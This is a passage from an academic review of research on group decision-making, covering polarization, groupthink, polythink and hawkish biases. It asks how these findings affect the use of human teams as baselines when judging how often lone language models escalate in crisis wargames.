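### Shifts that come from counting heads

Some apparent persuasion may come from how a group settles a disagreement. In *Group-Induced Extremization*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed experiments and found that a group's average position became more extreme mainly when members started on both sides of the issue, with a majority on one. They propose that the minority moves to the majority's side.

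If four advisers rate a strike at +2 on the scale from −5 to +5 and one rates it at −3, their average is +1. If the dissenter then adopts the others' rating, the average rises to +2, although the four supporters have not changed their minds. This is the majority scheme applied to a scale instead of a yes-or-no vote. Lamm and colleagues accept that it is not the only source of the shift.

Zajonc and his colleagues also tried to explain risky shift without assuming that any individual's taste for risk had changed. They listed other explanations too, including that people choose differently the second time because they know the problem better, and that members who like risk are more persuasive. In the control groups of the payoff experiments, men who chose alone a second time took 2.4 points more risk on the exam questions, but there was no significant change in the study of side effects. Familiarity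 may therefore explain some of the shift on the exam questions but little of it where the stakes were painful. The experimenter in the study of side effects noticed that members were eager to defer to anyone who found a particular side effect especially unpleasant, rather than to risk-takers, yet the groups still became bolder.

A real cabinet can also escalate without becoming more hawkish. Maoz (1990), in *Framing the National Interest*, argues that members sometimes change their choice because somebody manipulates the process. His examples, drawn from American and Israeli crises, include Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon. In December 1981 a majority of the cabinet rejected the plan for a large invasion, and several attempts to win support for a smaller one failed the following spring. Once the war had begun, the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, authorized advances that the cabinet had not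 approved and would almost certainly have refused. Those advances forced ministers to approve further measures against their better judgment.

Comparing the ministers' views in December with the cabinet's decisions in June would show a dramatic shift toward force. If discussion polarized the ministers, their private opinions should have shifted too, whereas manipulation could have changed only their votes. Researchers running a wargame can tell the two apart by collecting players' private answers after the team has decided. The distinction also affects how much of a team's escalation a model could be expected to match, since a single model call has no colleagues who can act before it has a say.

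### Groups facing an opponent

In the experiments on risk, groups gambled with their own money or comfort. A crisis involves an opponent, and other research suggests that groups treat opponents worse than individuals do.

Much of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each side might earn $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a side that defects against a cooperator earns $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut and colleagues pooled 130 comparisons of such conflicts between groups with those between individuals. Groups were generally more competitive, a difference psychologists call the individual–group discontinuity. Wildschut and colleagues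 attribute it to greater fear, since groups expect other groups to exploit them, and greater greed, since members can encourage each other to exploit the other side.

Polarization alone can't explain why groups defect more than individuals. If most individuals cooperate when they play alone, polarization should make groups even more cooperative. The presence of an opposing group also seems to push members toward defection, whatever their starting point. In a crisis game, that push would be toward escalation.

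*Nastiness in Groups*, by Michal Bauer and colleagues, reports a similar result from experiments with more than 10,000 people, including students, adolescents and nationally representative samples of adults. People were more willing to pay to destroy someone else's money when they decided in a group than when they decided alone. The results suggest that each member of a group feels less responsible for the harm. Diffusion of responsibility is a weak general explanation of polarization, but it may be a stronger one when a decision hurts somebody.

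How far these findings carry over to wargames depends on the game. In Schneider's International Crisis Wargame, only one side has players, so there is no rival team to fear. In a game with human teams on both sides, the discontinuity should appear more fully, and a lone model would look milder compared with those teams than with individual players. The laboratory games are also simpler than a crisis. Two groups that defect in a prisoner's dilemma can lose a few dollars, while two states that defect can lose cities, and fear of that loss might restrain a team as easily as fear of the opponent provokes it. Experiments in which players destroy a stranger's money for no gain measure malice, whereas a team that orders a blockade usually expects to gain something from it.

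### Experiments on foreign policy

Wallach and colleagues saw early that their results had military implications. They describe a head of state and advisers weighing action against a troublesome neighbouring country, and a staff of experts who must decide quickly whether ambiguous signals mean that an enemy attack is coming. Governments assume that the members of such groups check one another. Wallach and colleagues warn that working in a group might instead spread responsibility among the members and lead them to accept more risk, although they grant that nuclear decisions may involve forces specific to them.

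Andrew Semmel and Dean Minix brought the method into the study of foreign policy in the late 1970s, having students and military officers judge international crises alone and then in groups. Using two populations matters because polarization can push them in opposite directions. If the officers initially prefer force and the students prefer negotiation, discussion should move the two further apart. The average shift across all the groups could then be near zero even if every group had shifted.

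Robertson studied how the issue and the decision rule interact in *Political Decision Making in Small Groups* (1977), a University of Oklahoma dissertation. His student groups discussed five policy questions, including foreign policy and the balance between military and domestic spending. He varied how much information the groups received and the rule they used to decide, and he measured the shift from members' earlier answers separately for each question. Kertzer and colleagues ran three large group experiments on biases that favour hawkish choices, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022).

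The structure of the team probably matters as well. Wallach and colleagues suspected that groups shift toward risk when equals talk freely, and that differences in status block communication, so members remain cautious because they feel responsible for others. If so, a wargame team of students who have just met would take more risk than a team in which a general sits beside junior officials. Runyan expected groups to choose more risk when they were only advising someone else than when their decision was binding, because advisers have less to fear from failure. The human teams in the Stanford comparison advised a President whose decisions were scripted, so by Runyan's reasoning they were freer to recommend force than a team that gave the orders itself.

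Group size is another difficulty. The studies by Wallach and colleagues and by Bem and colleagues used groups of three, while crisis-game teams usually have three to six members. Some research, including Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt's *Components of group risk taking* (1967), suggests that larger groups shift more. If that holds for crisis games, results from groups of three would underestimate the shift in a six-person council.

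### What the view predicts for a model's score

Suppose players rate their response to a crisis from −5 (full concession) to +5 (all-out attack), and discussion moves a group's average 25% further from zero. Teams would then average +2.5 in a crisis where individuals average +2, and −2.5 in one where individuals average −2. A model that matches the average individual in both crises would look half a point too mild compared with teams in the first and half a point too aggressive in the second.

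If a researcher pooled the two crises, the errors would cancel and the model would appear to match the human teams perfectly. But the model's answers would differ by 4 points between the crises and the teams' answers would differ by 5, so the model would seem less sensitive to circumstances than people are. A human team can therefore be a misleading baseline even when its average is right.

Polarization therefore predicts that team baselines overstate individual escalation only where the players already lean toward force. Rivera and colleagues remark that humans in comparable wargames tend to be cautious. If those players were cautious before they began talking, discussion should have made them more so, and the teams would have shown more restraint than their members would have alone. A lone model that escalated as often as a lone person would then look reckless compared with the teams.

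*The Risky Shift in Policy Decision Making*, a comparison published in *Policy Sciences*, reports data from 432 professional decision-makers in ten nations. They moved consistently toward avoiding risk, the opposite of what Stoner's management students did. This doesn't contradict polarization if the decision-makers were cautious to begin with, but it means officials can't be assumed to shift in the same direction as undergraduates betting on exam questions.

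Discussion may even push a team in different directions within one game. If a team began with a mild preference for moving ships and a strong aversion to using nuclear weapons, discussion could strengthen both. Its members would then choose more conventional military action and less nuclear use than they would have alone. Whether a lone model looked too aggressive or too mild beside that team would depend on which action the researcher counted. To predict the direction of the error, researchers need to ask the players how they lean on each option before the players learn that a discussion is coming.

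## The view that a well-run group restrains escalation

Governments take crisis decisions to councils partly because they expect discussion to catch mistakes. If it does, a team of human players will escalate less than its members would have alone, and comparing a lone model with that team will overstate how aggressive the model is relative to a single person.

### Information, dissent and accountability

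A team knows more than any one of its members. The military commander may know that a strike would leave the fleet exposed, while the economic adviser knows that the rival is running short of fuel. Together they might decide to wait, even if either would have ordered the strike alone. Team members can also object to each other's proposals and have to justify their own. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, draws on the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock, who argue that people are more likely to criticize their own reasoning in advance when they must answer to an audience they think is well informed and powerful. A player who has to defend a strike to a general may therefore drop a bad argument before presenting it.

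The political scientist Alexander George turned these ideas into advice for presidents in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Multiple advocacy means that officials who favour different policies argue for them in front of the president, under rules that keep the contest fair. George thought disagreement alone was not enough. He also wanted the advocates to have comparable information, competence and staff, the president or a trusted aide to supervise the debate, and enough time for people to answer each other. The aide should be a neutral manager, so a national security adviser who is pushing his own policy can't do the job well.

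George claimed that multiple advocacy improves how a group finds and appraises options, not that it leads to fewer wars. A thorough debate can also establish that a blockade will fail and that only an air strike will work. Multiple advocacy therefore makes a team calmer only if hasty decisions tend to err toward force. Kennedy's Executive Committee is the usual example of deliberation restraining escalation. On the first day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and most of the committee leaned toward an air strike, and after several days of argument he chose a naval blockade. But he also had those days to think, so the argument may not have been what changed his mind. A wargame comparison likewise can't separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of time if teams take two hours over a move and solo players take five minutes.

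Like-minded teams may be able to get some dissent from a language model. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, had one write the objections of absent people, such as local shop owners, for 19 students debating how to make their campus greener. The students said afterwards that they could better understand arguments against their own views. The study had no control group, though, and the students had also spent the day in other discussions.

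Saunders calls the evidence for the benefits of multiple advocacy elusive. Experiments on simpler decisions give the view better support.

### Teams in repeated games

*Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviewed economists' experiments and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose what standard game theory predicts. Whether that makes them calmer depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the theory predicts that both sides will defect, so groups should defect more often than individuals.

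Repeating the game changes the incentives. With the payoffs used earlier ($3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $5 for defecting against a cooperator), ten rounds of cooperation earn each side $30 and ten rounds of defection earn $10. A side that defects in round one gains $2 but may lose $2 in every later round if its opponent stops cooperating. In the last round there is no later cooperation to protect, so both sides have a reason to defect. If both expect that, they have no later cooperation to protect in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this unravelling, and perfectly strategic players who trusted each other to reason this way would never cooperate.

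In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Kagel and McGee (2016) compared two-person teams with individuals. The teams cooperated significantly less than the individuals at first but soon cooperated more. In their discussions, team members noted that cooperation paid better and that their opponents would probably see this too, even though they fully expected defection near the end. Teams also tended to keep the same pattern of defection from game to game, which limited the unravelling of cooperation. The teams were shrewd about their opponents but did not defect constantly, although theory predicts that they would.

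Cooper and Kagel (2023) found in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that, in games with no fixed last round, teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals and their cooperation was more stable. The 2022 version of their paper describes a control in which some players were in fixed pairs with a silent partner who had no input into the decisions. These players behaved much like individuals, so the effect of team play came largely from talking and deciding together.

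These results support using teams as a calm baseline only in long games with practised players. Most crisis teams play once, and in Schneider's International Crisis Wargame they have no live opponent to learn to cooperate with. Teams in a one-off wargame may therefore be at the stage where Kagel and McGee's teams were still less cooperative than individuals.

It also matters whether players know which round is last and whether they can talk to their opponents. A known last round tempts human teams to defect, so human teams might also have escalated in Payne's deadline games, and some of what looks like GPT-5.2's character could come from the deadline. When Kagel (2018), in *Cooperation through communication*, let opponents talk freely, both teams and individuals cooperated 95% to 100% of the time in the first round, leaving almost no room for a deliberation effect. A crisis game with a hotline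 might likewise show little difference between teams and solo players, at least if both sides plainly gain from restraint.

### Holding back in company

In *Groups Are More Libertarian than Individuals* (*Management Science*, 2026), Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues asked whether groups are as willing as individuals to interfere with other people's choices. Students could remove options from another participant's menu, or leave an option available and recommend against it. One menu offered money now or a larger sum in six months, and the other offered ways to divide money between the participant and a climate charity. The students received a fixed payment whatever they decided.

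All 303 students first decided alone. Then 111 decided alone again, while the other 192 formed 96 pairs, discussed the question in a typed chat and had to agree on a decision. The pairs interfered 26% of the time, compared with 51% for the individuals.

| Menu | Individuals, second decision | Pairs, if their first answers had simply been combined | Pairs, actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money now or later | 40% | 31% | 11% |
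| Self or charity | 62% | 51% | 41% |

The middle column shows a nominal team, for which Doerrenberg and colleagues assumed that two students who had both interfered alone would interfere together, that two who had not would refrain, and that mixed pairs would split evenly. Real pairs interfered less than this on both menus, although the difference on the charity menu was only marginally significant. The gap is wider when pairs are compared with individuals who decided twice, because those individuals interfered more than the pairs' members had in their initial solo decisions. On the first menu, the estimated effect of deliberation is −20 points relative to the nominal team and −29 points relative to the individuals who decided twice.

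The pairs leaned against interfering. If both students had interfered when deciding alone, the pair interfered 68% of the time. The rate was 26% when only one had and 4% when neither had. If pairs of crisis advisers decided the same way, and half of all advisers would escalate alone, pairs would escalate 31% of the time (0.25 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.04). A model that matched the average adviser would then look 19 percentage points too aggressive when compared with the pairs.

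Judging by the chat logs, most of the restraint was present before anyone had argued for it. The first proposals contained about as much interference as the final decisions, 14% against 11% on the first menu and 42% against 41% on the second. They would have contained more if discussion had persuaded the interferers. Students who had interfered when deciding alone were just as likely as the others to speak first, but only 61% of those who did proposed interfering. Among first speakers who had left the menus alone, 95% proposed doing so again.

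Two further experiments support this reading. In one, students could choose whether to make a second decision. Of those who had interfered the first time, 81% opted in when they would decide alone and 60% when they would decide with someone else. The others were about equally willing in both cases. In the other experiment, each student decided alone, but some knew they would have to announce their choices to the room. The share who interfered at least once was 69% in private and 56% in public. Doerrenberg and colleagues estimate that this social pressure might account for more than half of the difference between groups and individuals, though they acknowledge that the experiments are not directly comparable.

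Social pressure restrains people only from actions they expect others to disapprove of. These students may have expected their peers to value freedom of choice. Officers on a council may expect their peers to value firmness, in which case a member who favours a concession would stay quiet. Removing an item from a stranger's menu is also very different from firing a missile, and a pair has no majority for a member to join.

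The result also shows that the measured effect of deliberation depends on which actions researchers count. The pairs often replaced a ban with a recommendation, and the share who did neither was about the same as among individuals. A researcher who counted only bans would therefore have found a large effect, which would have disappeared if any attempt to influence the other person counted. A crisis team might similarly replace a strike with a protest note, and its escalation rate would then depend on whether the protest counted as escalation.

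### Groupthink and its tests

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972, revised 1982), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis described how group discussion can fail to restrain anyone. He thought the main condition for this failure was a cohesive group whose members value belonging to it. The danger grows if the group is insulated from outside advice, its leader announces a preference early, it has no orderly method for weighing options, or its members have similar backgrounds. Stress adds to the danger, especially after a recent failure or when nobody sees a better option than the leader's.

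Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and take their own morality for granted. They explain away warnings and see their opponents as stupid or evil. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for agreement, and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader.

Janis's cases of groupthink included the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, Truman's decision to send troops into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation in Vietnam. The revised edition added the Watergate cover-up. For contrast, he used the Marshall Plan and the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Kennedy led many of the people who had approved the Bay of Pigs plan 18 months earlier. Kennedy had since told his advisers to be sceptical, brought in outside experts and stayed away from some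 meetings so that people would speak freely. Groupthink doesn't always lead to aggression, since the commanders in Hawaii before Pearl Harbor had agreed that no attack was about to happen.

Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, so he could find symptoms of groupthink in the failures and good procedure in the successes. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) rated the decision process in 19 American crises since the Second World War and found that poorer procedure went with worse results for American interests and more international conflict. Schafer and Crichlow (2010), in *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, studied 39 foreign-policy cases from nine administrations. They also found that better process went with better results, and traced the quality of the process to the leader's personality and the way the group was set up. This is some of the best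 evidence that a well-run group restrains escalation. But easier crises may allow both better procedure and better results, and the historians who described the meetings knew how each crisis had ended, which may have influenced their descriptions.

Experiments can avoid that hindsight, and their results have been mixed. James Esser reviewed both kinds of research in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) and found a small but growing body of evidence. Cohesion is central to Janis's theory, but in the laboratory it often had little effect or the opposite of the one he predicted. In an experiment by Flowers (1977), groups with an open leader suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups with a directive leader, whether or not the members were close. Leana (1985) found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of non-cohesive groups, perhaps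 because people find it easier to disagree with friends.

Janis's theory is hard to test partly because a laboratory can't easily create the conditions he described. Strangers who spend an hour together are hardly a cohesive group, and none of them fears a war. Experimenters have also usually tested one or two of the conditions at a time, so a null result for cohesion doesn't show what cohesion does in combination with a directive leader and a serious threat. Crisis wargames have similar limits. A team of experts who met that morning is unlikely to suffer from the loyalty Janis described, but an Executive who announces a plan in the first minute could still narrow the team's discussion.

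### Groups that never agree

Some groups disagree too much. 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius, in *Beyond Groupthink* (1997), point out that many high-level bodies can't reach a consensus. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* (2016), call this polythink, a state in which members hold so many conflicting views of a problem and its solutions that the group becomes disjointed or stuck. They place polythink and groupthink at opposite ends of a scale, with good decision-making near the middle.

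The symptoms Mintz and Wayne list include personal conflict, leaks to the press, and advisers who frame the same option in competing ways. The group may also settle for whatever nobody strongly objects to, or fail to decide. When the Obama administration planned its withdrawal from Iraq, some commanders favoured 23 months and Obama had promised 16. The administration chose 19, which Mintz and Wayne attribute mainly to a wish to balance the two sides. They also argue that it fell back on containing Iran in 2009 because it could not agree on anything new.

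They propose to measure polythink by listing each member's options and the criteria for judging them, then checking how far the lists overlap. If one minister is choosing between sanctions and talks on diplomatic grounds while another is choosing between an air strike and a blockade on military grounds, their lists have nothing in common. Overlap is easier to check than the symptoms, since groupthink and polythink can both leave a group considering too few options.

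Polythink can make a badly run team look calm, because deadlock counts as restraint when the game opens in peacetime. If the game opens during a bombing campaign, the same deadlock lets the bombing continue. A low escalation rate among human teams is therefore weak evidence that they deliberated well, unless the researcher also has a record of what they said.

### Who sits on the team and who decides

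Even a well-run discussion depends on who takes part in it. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, using records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They could not survey the 1,134 people who spoke in these meetings, so they trained a statistical model on a Cold War survey of foreign-policy elites. The model predicted hawkishness, or readiness to favour force, from characteristics such as party, education and military service. They then applied it to the speakers. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Eisenhower, scores 0.72 and Eisenhower scores 0.38.

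The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which Jost and colleagues classed 702 as conflictual, meaning anything from a threat to the use of force. They measured each group's hawkishness by weighting each adviser's hawkishness by how often that adviser spoke. With other factors held constant, the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 for the most dovish group to 0.42 for the most hawkish. Their estimate implies that a more ordinary increase of 0.1 on this scale goes with about 35% more conflictual decisions.

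The president's own hawkishness had no systematic effect, with expected decisions of 0.26 for the most dovish president and 0.28 for the most hawkish. Jost and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the study covers only eight presidents. They also considered whether presidents pick advisers who agree with them, or invite hawks when they already want conflict. Advisers' hawkishness varied far more within administrations than between them, and the pattern held when the researchers set the meetings aside and compared senior advisers' leanings with the number of military disputes the country entered each month. Advisers were not randomly assigned to presidents, so a hidden cause is still possible. In a sample of the meetings, 64% contained some debate.

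Saunders thinks the leader's experience matters a lot. She compares the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, in which a father and son employed many of the same advisers. In her account, experienced presidents can spot gaps in a plan, and their advisers prepare more carefully because they expect hard questions. Advisers to an inexperienced president have more freedom to define the problem. In 2003, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, planned to remove Saddam Hussein with a small force, and the administration did little to guard against trouble afterwards. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was the insider best placed to argue against this, but the administration sidelined him. Saunders also cites Zhu's study of corporate boards, which found that minority directors limited group polarization more when they had experience of the kind of deal under discussion.

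Jost and colleagues found in their records that hawkish advisers moved decisions about as much under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. This finding and Saunders's can both be right, because Saunders explains how well leaders judge and reduce the risks of a war, while Jost and colleagues count conflictual decisions. An experienced leader might start as many fights as an inexperienced one but plan them better. A wargame that records only whether a team used force would miss that difference.

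In a human baseline, the make-up of a team can matter as much as the scenario. Suppose a council of five has two hawks, who would each escalate 70% of the time, and three doves, who would each do so 20% of the time. If they vote independently and the majority wins, the council escalates 28% of the time. If a hawk replaces one of the doves, it escalates 51% of the time. That 23-point change is larger than the 19-point effect that the provocation discussed earlier had on majority teams. A study that recruits officers for one version of a scenario and students for the other could easily mistake a difference between the participants for an effect of the scenario.

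Giving one member the final say can matter even more. If the same five people only advise and the leader follows his or her own preference, the council escalates 70% of the time under a hawk and 20% under a dove. Where players choose their own Executive, as in the Hoover format, a few minutes of conversation before the game could affect the outcome more than anything in the briefing. The effect would be smaller if Executives usually go along with their advisers, as the presidents in Jost and colleagues' records often seem to have done.

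## The view that groups repeat the biases of individuals

Accounts of polarization and of careful deliberation both assume that discussion changes a team's decisions, though in different ways. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne argue that discussion makes little difference to some well-known errors of judgement, and that groups show these biases about as strongly as individuals do.

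The view that groups repeat the biases of individuals responds to an old objection in international relations. Psychologists have found many biases in individuals, and political scientists have used those biases to explain wars. Critics reply that cabinets and councils make foreign policy, and that individual errors may cancel out when people decide together. Scholars call this the aggregation problem. It also arises when the results of human wargame teams are treated as a measure of how people play.

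### Three biases, alone and in chat groups

For *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer and colleagues recruited American adults online in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 760 decided alone, and 3,213 decided in 771 groups of three to five people who talked by text chat. In 406 of the groups, which the researchers call horizontal, the members had equal standing and decided together. In the other 365, a leader made the final choice. The study used three scenarios, each testing a bias that can make conflict more likely.

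One such bias was the tendency to take risks to avoid a loss. The classic demonstration is a 1981 problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. In this version, 28% of people took the gamble. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of no deaths, 78% took it. Kertzer and colleagues likewise described lives as either saved or lost. The bias matters for war because a government that regards a province as stolen may gamble on an invasion that it would reject if it regarded the province as a possible gain.

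Another scenario, about a ship that sank off North Korea, tested the intentionality bias, which is the tendency to see a harmful event as deliberate. A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate against a state that did not cause it.

The remaining scenario, a trade proposal between the United States and China, tested reactive devaluation, which is the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. American officials, for example, may see a tariff cut as generous if Washington drafted it but suspect a trap if Beijing did. If officials in both governments react this way, they can reject terms that would suit both sides.

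The figures below are the approximate effects of each treatment on the answers:

| Bias | People deciding alone | Horizontal groups | Groups with a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks to avoid losses | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Seeing harm as deliberate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Devaluing an adversary's offer | No clear effect | Clear effect | No clear effect |

Describing the outcomes as deaths raised the share who gambled by about 33 percentage points, an effect of 0.33 on risky choice. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that groups are just as susceptible to these biases as individuals, and that neither group structure significantly reduced bias.

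"Just as susceptible" may understate the bias of groups with a leader. If half of each kind of group saw each description, the 18-point difference between those groups and individuals has a margin of error of about ±12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The leaders were ordinary participants, so if they had ignored their groups, they should have shown the same effect as people deciding alone. Either the discussion strengthened the leaders' bias or the leaders went along with majorities that exaggerated it. The 7-point difference for horizontal groups is well within the margin of error.

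The matching results for the sunken ship are weaker evidence than they look. If 0.10 is also a difference between shares, the margin of error for either kind of group is about ±0.10. An experiment of this size could easily have missed the change if discussion had removed most of the bias or nearly doubled it.

### Why only the horizontal groups devalued the Chinese offer

Reactive devaluation is an odd case for the claim that groups repeat individual biases, because individuals showed no clear sign of it. The result for horizontal groups also depended on the rule used to combine members' answers into one choice.

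A small bias shared equally by everyone could produce this whole pattern. For example, 60% of people might accept the proposal when they think it is American and 54% when they think it is Chinese. With 380 individuals in each version, the margin of error on that 6-point gap is about ±7 points, so the researchers would report no clear effect. In groups of five that vote independently and follow the majority, acceptance would fall from 68% to 57%, an 11-point gap that would be statistically significant with about 200 groups in each version. If acceptance required all five votes, the rates would be 7.8% and 4.6%, and the gap would no longer be significant. Groups whose leader decides alone would keep the original 6-point gap, with a margin of error of about ±10 points.

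These rates are invented, and discussion may also have led members to encourage each other's suspicion of China. But the table alone doesn't show that horizontal groups are more suspicious of adversaries than individuals are, because a majority vote can reveal a bias that was too small to detect in individual voters.

### Mixed groups

Kertzer and colleagues found that diverse groups showed about as much bias as more homogeneous ones and were marginally more prone to dissent. A nearly universal bias would explain why diversity did not reduce it. Many people hope a mixed team will correct itself because members with different backgrounds make different mistakes, but five people with different politics may all prefer to gamble when they read about deaths, leaving no unbiased member to correct the others.

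That result is compatible with the archival evidence that Jost and colleagues collected, in which groups of more hawkish presidential advisers were associated with more conflictual decisions. Jost and colleagues related the advisers' general readiness to favour force to how often the government chose conflict, while Kertzer and colleagues measured how much a change in the scenario altered a group's answer. For example, the same change in wording might lead a council of doves to choose force 30% of the time instead of 20%, and a council of hawks 70% instead of 60%. Both shift by 10 points, but the hawks choose force far more often under either wording.

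### From equal bias to equal hawkishness

The authors have also presented a stronger reading of their results to the public. The Harvard Gazette article *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022) says a committee would "possibly" have ordered the invasion of Ukraine that Vladimir Putin ordered. It calls the idea that groups make more balanced and less hawkish decisions a myth. Wayne says in the article that groups may be just as likely as individuals to move policy in hawkish directions.

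On this view, if groups and individuals behave alike in wargames, the human deliberation effect is zero. A team's escalation rate is then a fair estimate of a single person's, and a researcher can compare it directly with a lone model's. The difference in format between the human and model games would matter little, and a human solo condition would add expense with no benefit.

Kertzer and colleagues' experiments can't support this argument, because they measure the size of a bias, and the argument needs the level of escalation. The size of a bias is the difference that a treatment makes, such as the extra share of players who gamble when they read about deaths. The level is the share who gamble at all. Two kinds of player can have the same bias at very different levels, as in these made-up results:

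| Player | Gambles when outcomes are lives saved | Gambles when outcomes are lives lost | Size of the bias | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People deciding alone | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 35% |
| Human teams | 45% | 75% | 30 points | 60% |
| Lone model | 35% | 35% | 0 points | 35% |

Here the teams are exactly as biased as the individuals but gamble far more often. The model gambles as often as a person deciding alone, so it looks 25 points too cautious compared with the teams. A researcher testing whether the model shares the human bias toward gambling on losses could compare it with either group and would correctly find that it doesn't.

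A team baseline may be good enough for studies of how much a scenario detail changes the choices of models compared with those of people, because there is evidence that groups and individuals respond alike, at least for the biases that Kertzer and colleagues tested. That evidence is not relevant to whether models escalate more often than people.

Even the size of a bias is hard to interpret without knowing what share of individuals gamble in each condition, because majority voting distorts it, as it did the effect of the provocation discussed earlier. If the share rose from 33.5% to 66.5%, independent majority votes in groups of five would increase the 33-point effect to 58 points. If it rose from 10% to 43%, they would increase the effect to only 36 points. The horizontal groups' effect of about 40 points would suggest that discussion had weakened the bias in the first case and had done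 almost nothing in the second.

The journal publishes the dataset alongside the article, so a researcher can calculate how often individuals, horizontal groups and groups with a leader gambled. But gambling with lives differs from escalating, because neither programme in the disease problem is more violent than the other. Drop-outs could also distort these rates. An online chat group can start only when enough people have logged in, and it loses members who get bored. If impatient people both leave groups early and like gambles, the groups that finish will be more cautious than the individuals even before discussion begins. Drop-outs should distort the size of the bias less, because researchers measure it by comparing groups with other groups that waited just as long.

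### Strangers, text and low stakes

The participants were members of the public, while crisis wargames often recruit officials and officers. Kertzer has argued elsewhere that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions, and that many of the gaps between the two groups' attitudes come from their composition rather than from expertise. If he is right, the size of a bias measured in the public may carry over to officials fairly well. The average level of hawkishness would carry over less well, because a group of colonels and a random sample of voters contain different proportions of hawks.

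In McGuire and colleagues' experiment on gains and losses, the pattern found in face-to-face groups almost vanished when the groups used a computer network. Kertzer and colleagues' groups used text chat, so their members may have influenced each other less than members of a wargame team would, which would make groups and individuals look more alike than they are. The members were also strangers who talked for only a few minutes, which left little time for the loyalty that Janis blamed for groupthink, or for the preparation and argument that George recommended to presidents. Their result applies better to a hastily assembled group of equals, or to one whose leader has no authority outside the chat, than to a practised staff.

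Participants in the study faced no real consequences for answering badly. Careless answers could hide a difference between groups and individuals, but they would also tend to weaken the biases in both, and the framing effect was large. Low stakes are more likely to distort how much force people choose than the direction in which a change of wording shifts their choices. A person might order a strike in a survey but hesitate before a real one, and still be more willing to gamble when the briefing describes outcomes as deaths.

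### A crisis game with one player or five

A more recent experiment, *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025), does compare how often individuals and teams choose to fight. Sides of one or five people played a simplified crisis for money, in which one country has threatened another. The threatened country is equally likely to be strong or weak, knows which it is, and chooses to fight or give in. If it fights, the country that made the threat must choose between fighting and backing down without knowing its opponent's strength. A strong country should always fight. A weak one may bluff by fighting, hoping the other side backs down.

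A small example shows why the other side's decision rule matters. Say that giving in costs a weak country $1, a successful bluff earns it $1, and a bluff that ends in a fight costs it $2. If the rival fights with probability p, the average return from bluffing is

> (1 − p) × 1 − p × 2 = 1 − 3p

Bluffing beats giving in, which always loses $1, as long as the chance that the rival fights is below two-thirds. If the rival is a team of five whose members would each vote to fight 30% of the time, it fights 16% of the time under majority rule, and bluffing gains 51 cents on average. If the team instead fights unless all five vote against it, it fights 83% of the time, and bluffing loses about $1.50 on average. The weak country should bluff against the first team and give in to the second, although the members of both are equally willing to fight.

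The teams in the experiment used these same two rules. Kim and colleagues call the second one unanimity, because peace requires every vote. Their theory, team equilibrium, assumes that members of a team want the same thing on average, but that each has a private inclination one way or the other. Members vote for what seems best to them, given how often they expect the opposing team to fight, and the voting rule turns their votes into an action. In equilibrium, the fighting rates that members expect match the rates their votes produce. A calculation from individual rates, like the one above, is only the first step, because a team that learns its rival fights 83% of the time will change its own votes.

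The voting rule significantly changed the outcomes, in the directions the theory predicts. The standard prediction for rational individuals fitted the data poorly, and a model in which weak countries and their rivals toss a coin fitted better. Kim and colleagues also found that teams were more likely than individuals to choose the best response to how their opponents were actually playing. Yet the teams' outcomes were no closer to the standard prediction than the individuals' were, because the voting rule moved them away from it.

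This counts against treating a team as interchangeable with a person, even when its members are no more aggressive than anyone else. It doesn't measure the effect of discussion, because the five members voted at the same time without talking. In the same paper, Kim and Palfrey describe their earlier experiment, which comes closer to measuring that effect. It compared individuals with five-person teams in prisoner's dilemmas and a coordination game. Some teams took a majority vote immediately, some held a poll first, and some chatted first. Polls and chats both produced bandwagons, in which members joined the side that seemed to be winning. In the prisoner's dilemmas with a weaker temptation to defect, the teams cooperated more than individuals did.

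A shift toward the majority after a poll alone counts against the idea that groups pass on individual preferences unchanged. It also suggests that some of the apparent effect of argument may come from learning how many members hold each view.

### Pairs who start more fights

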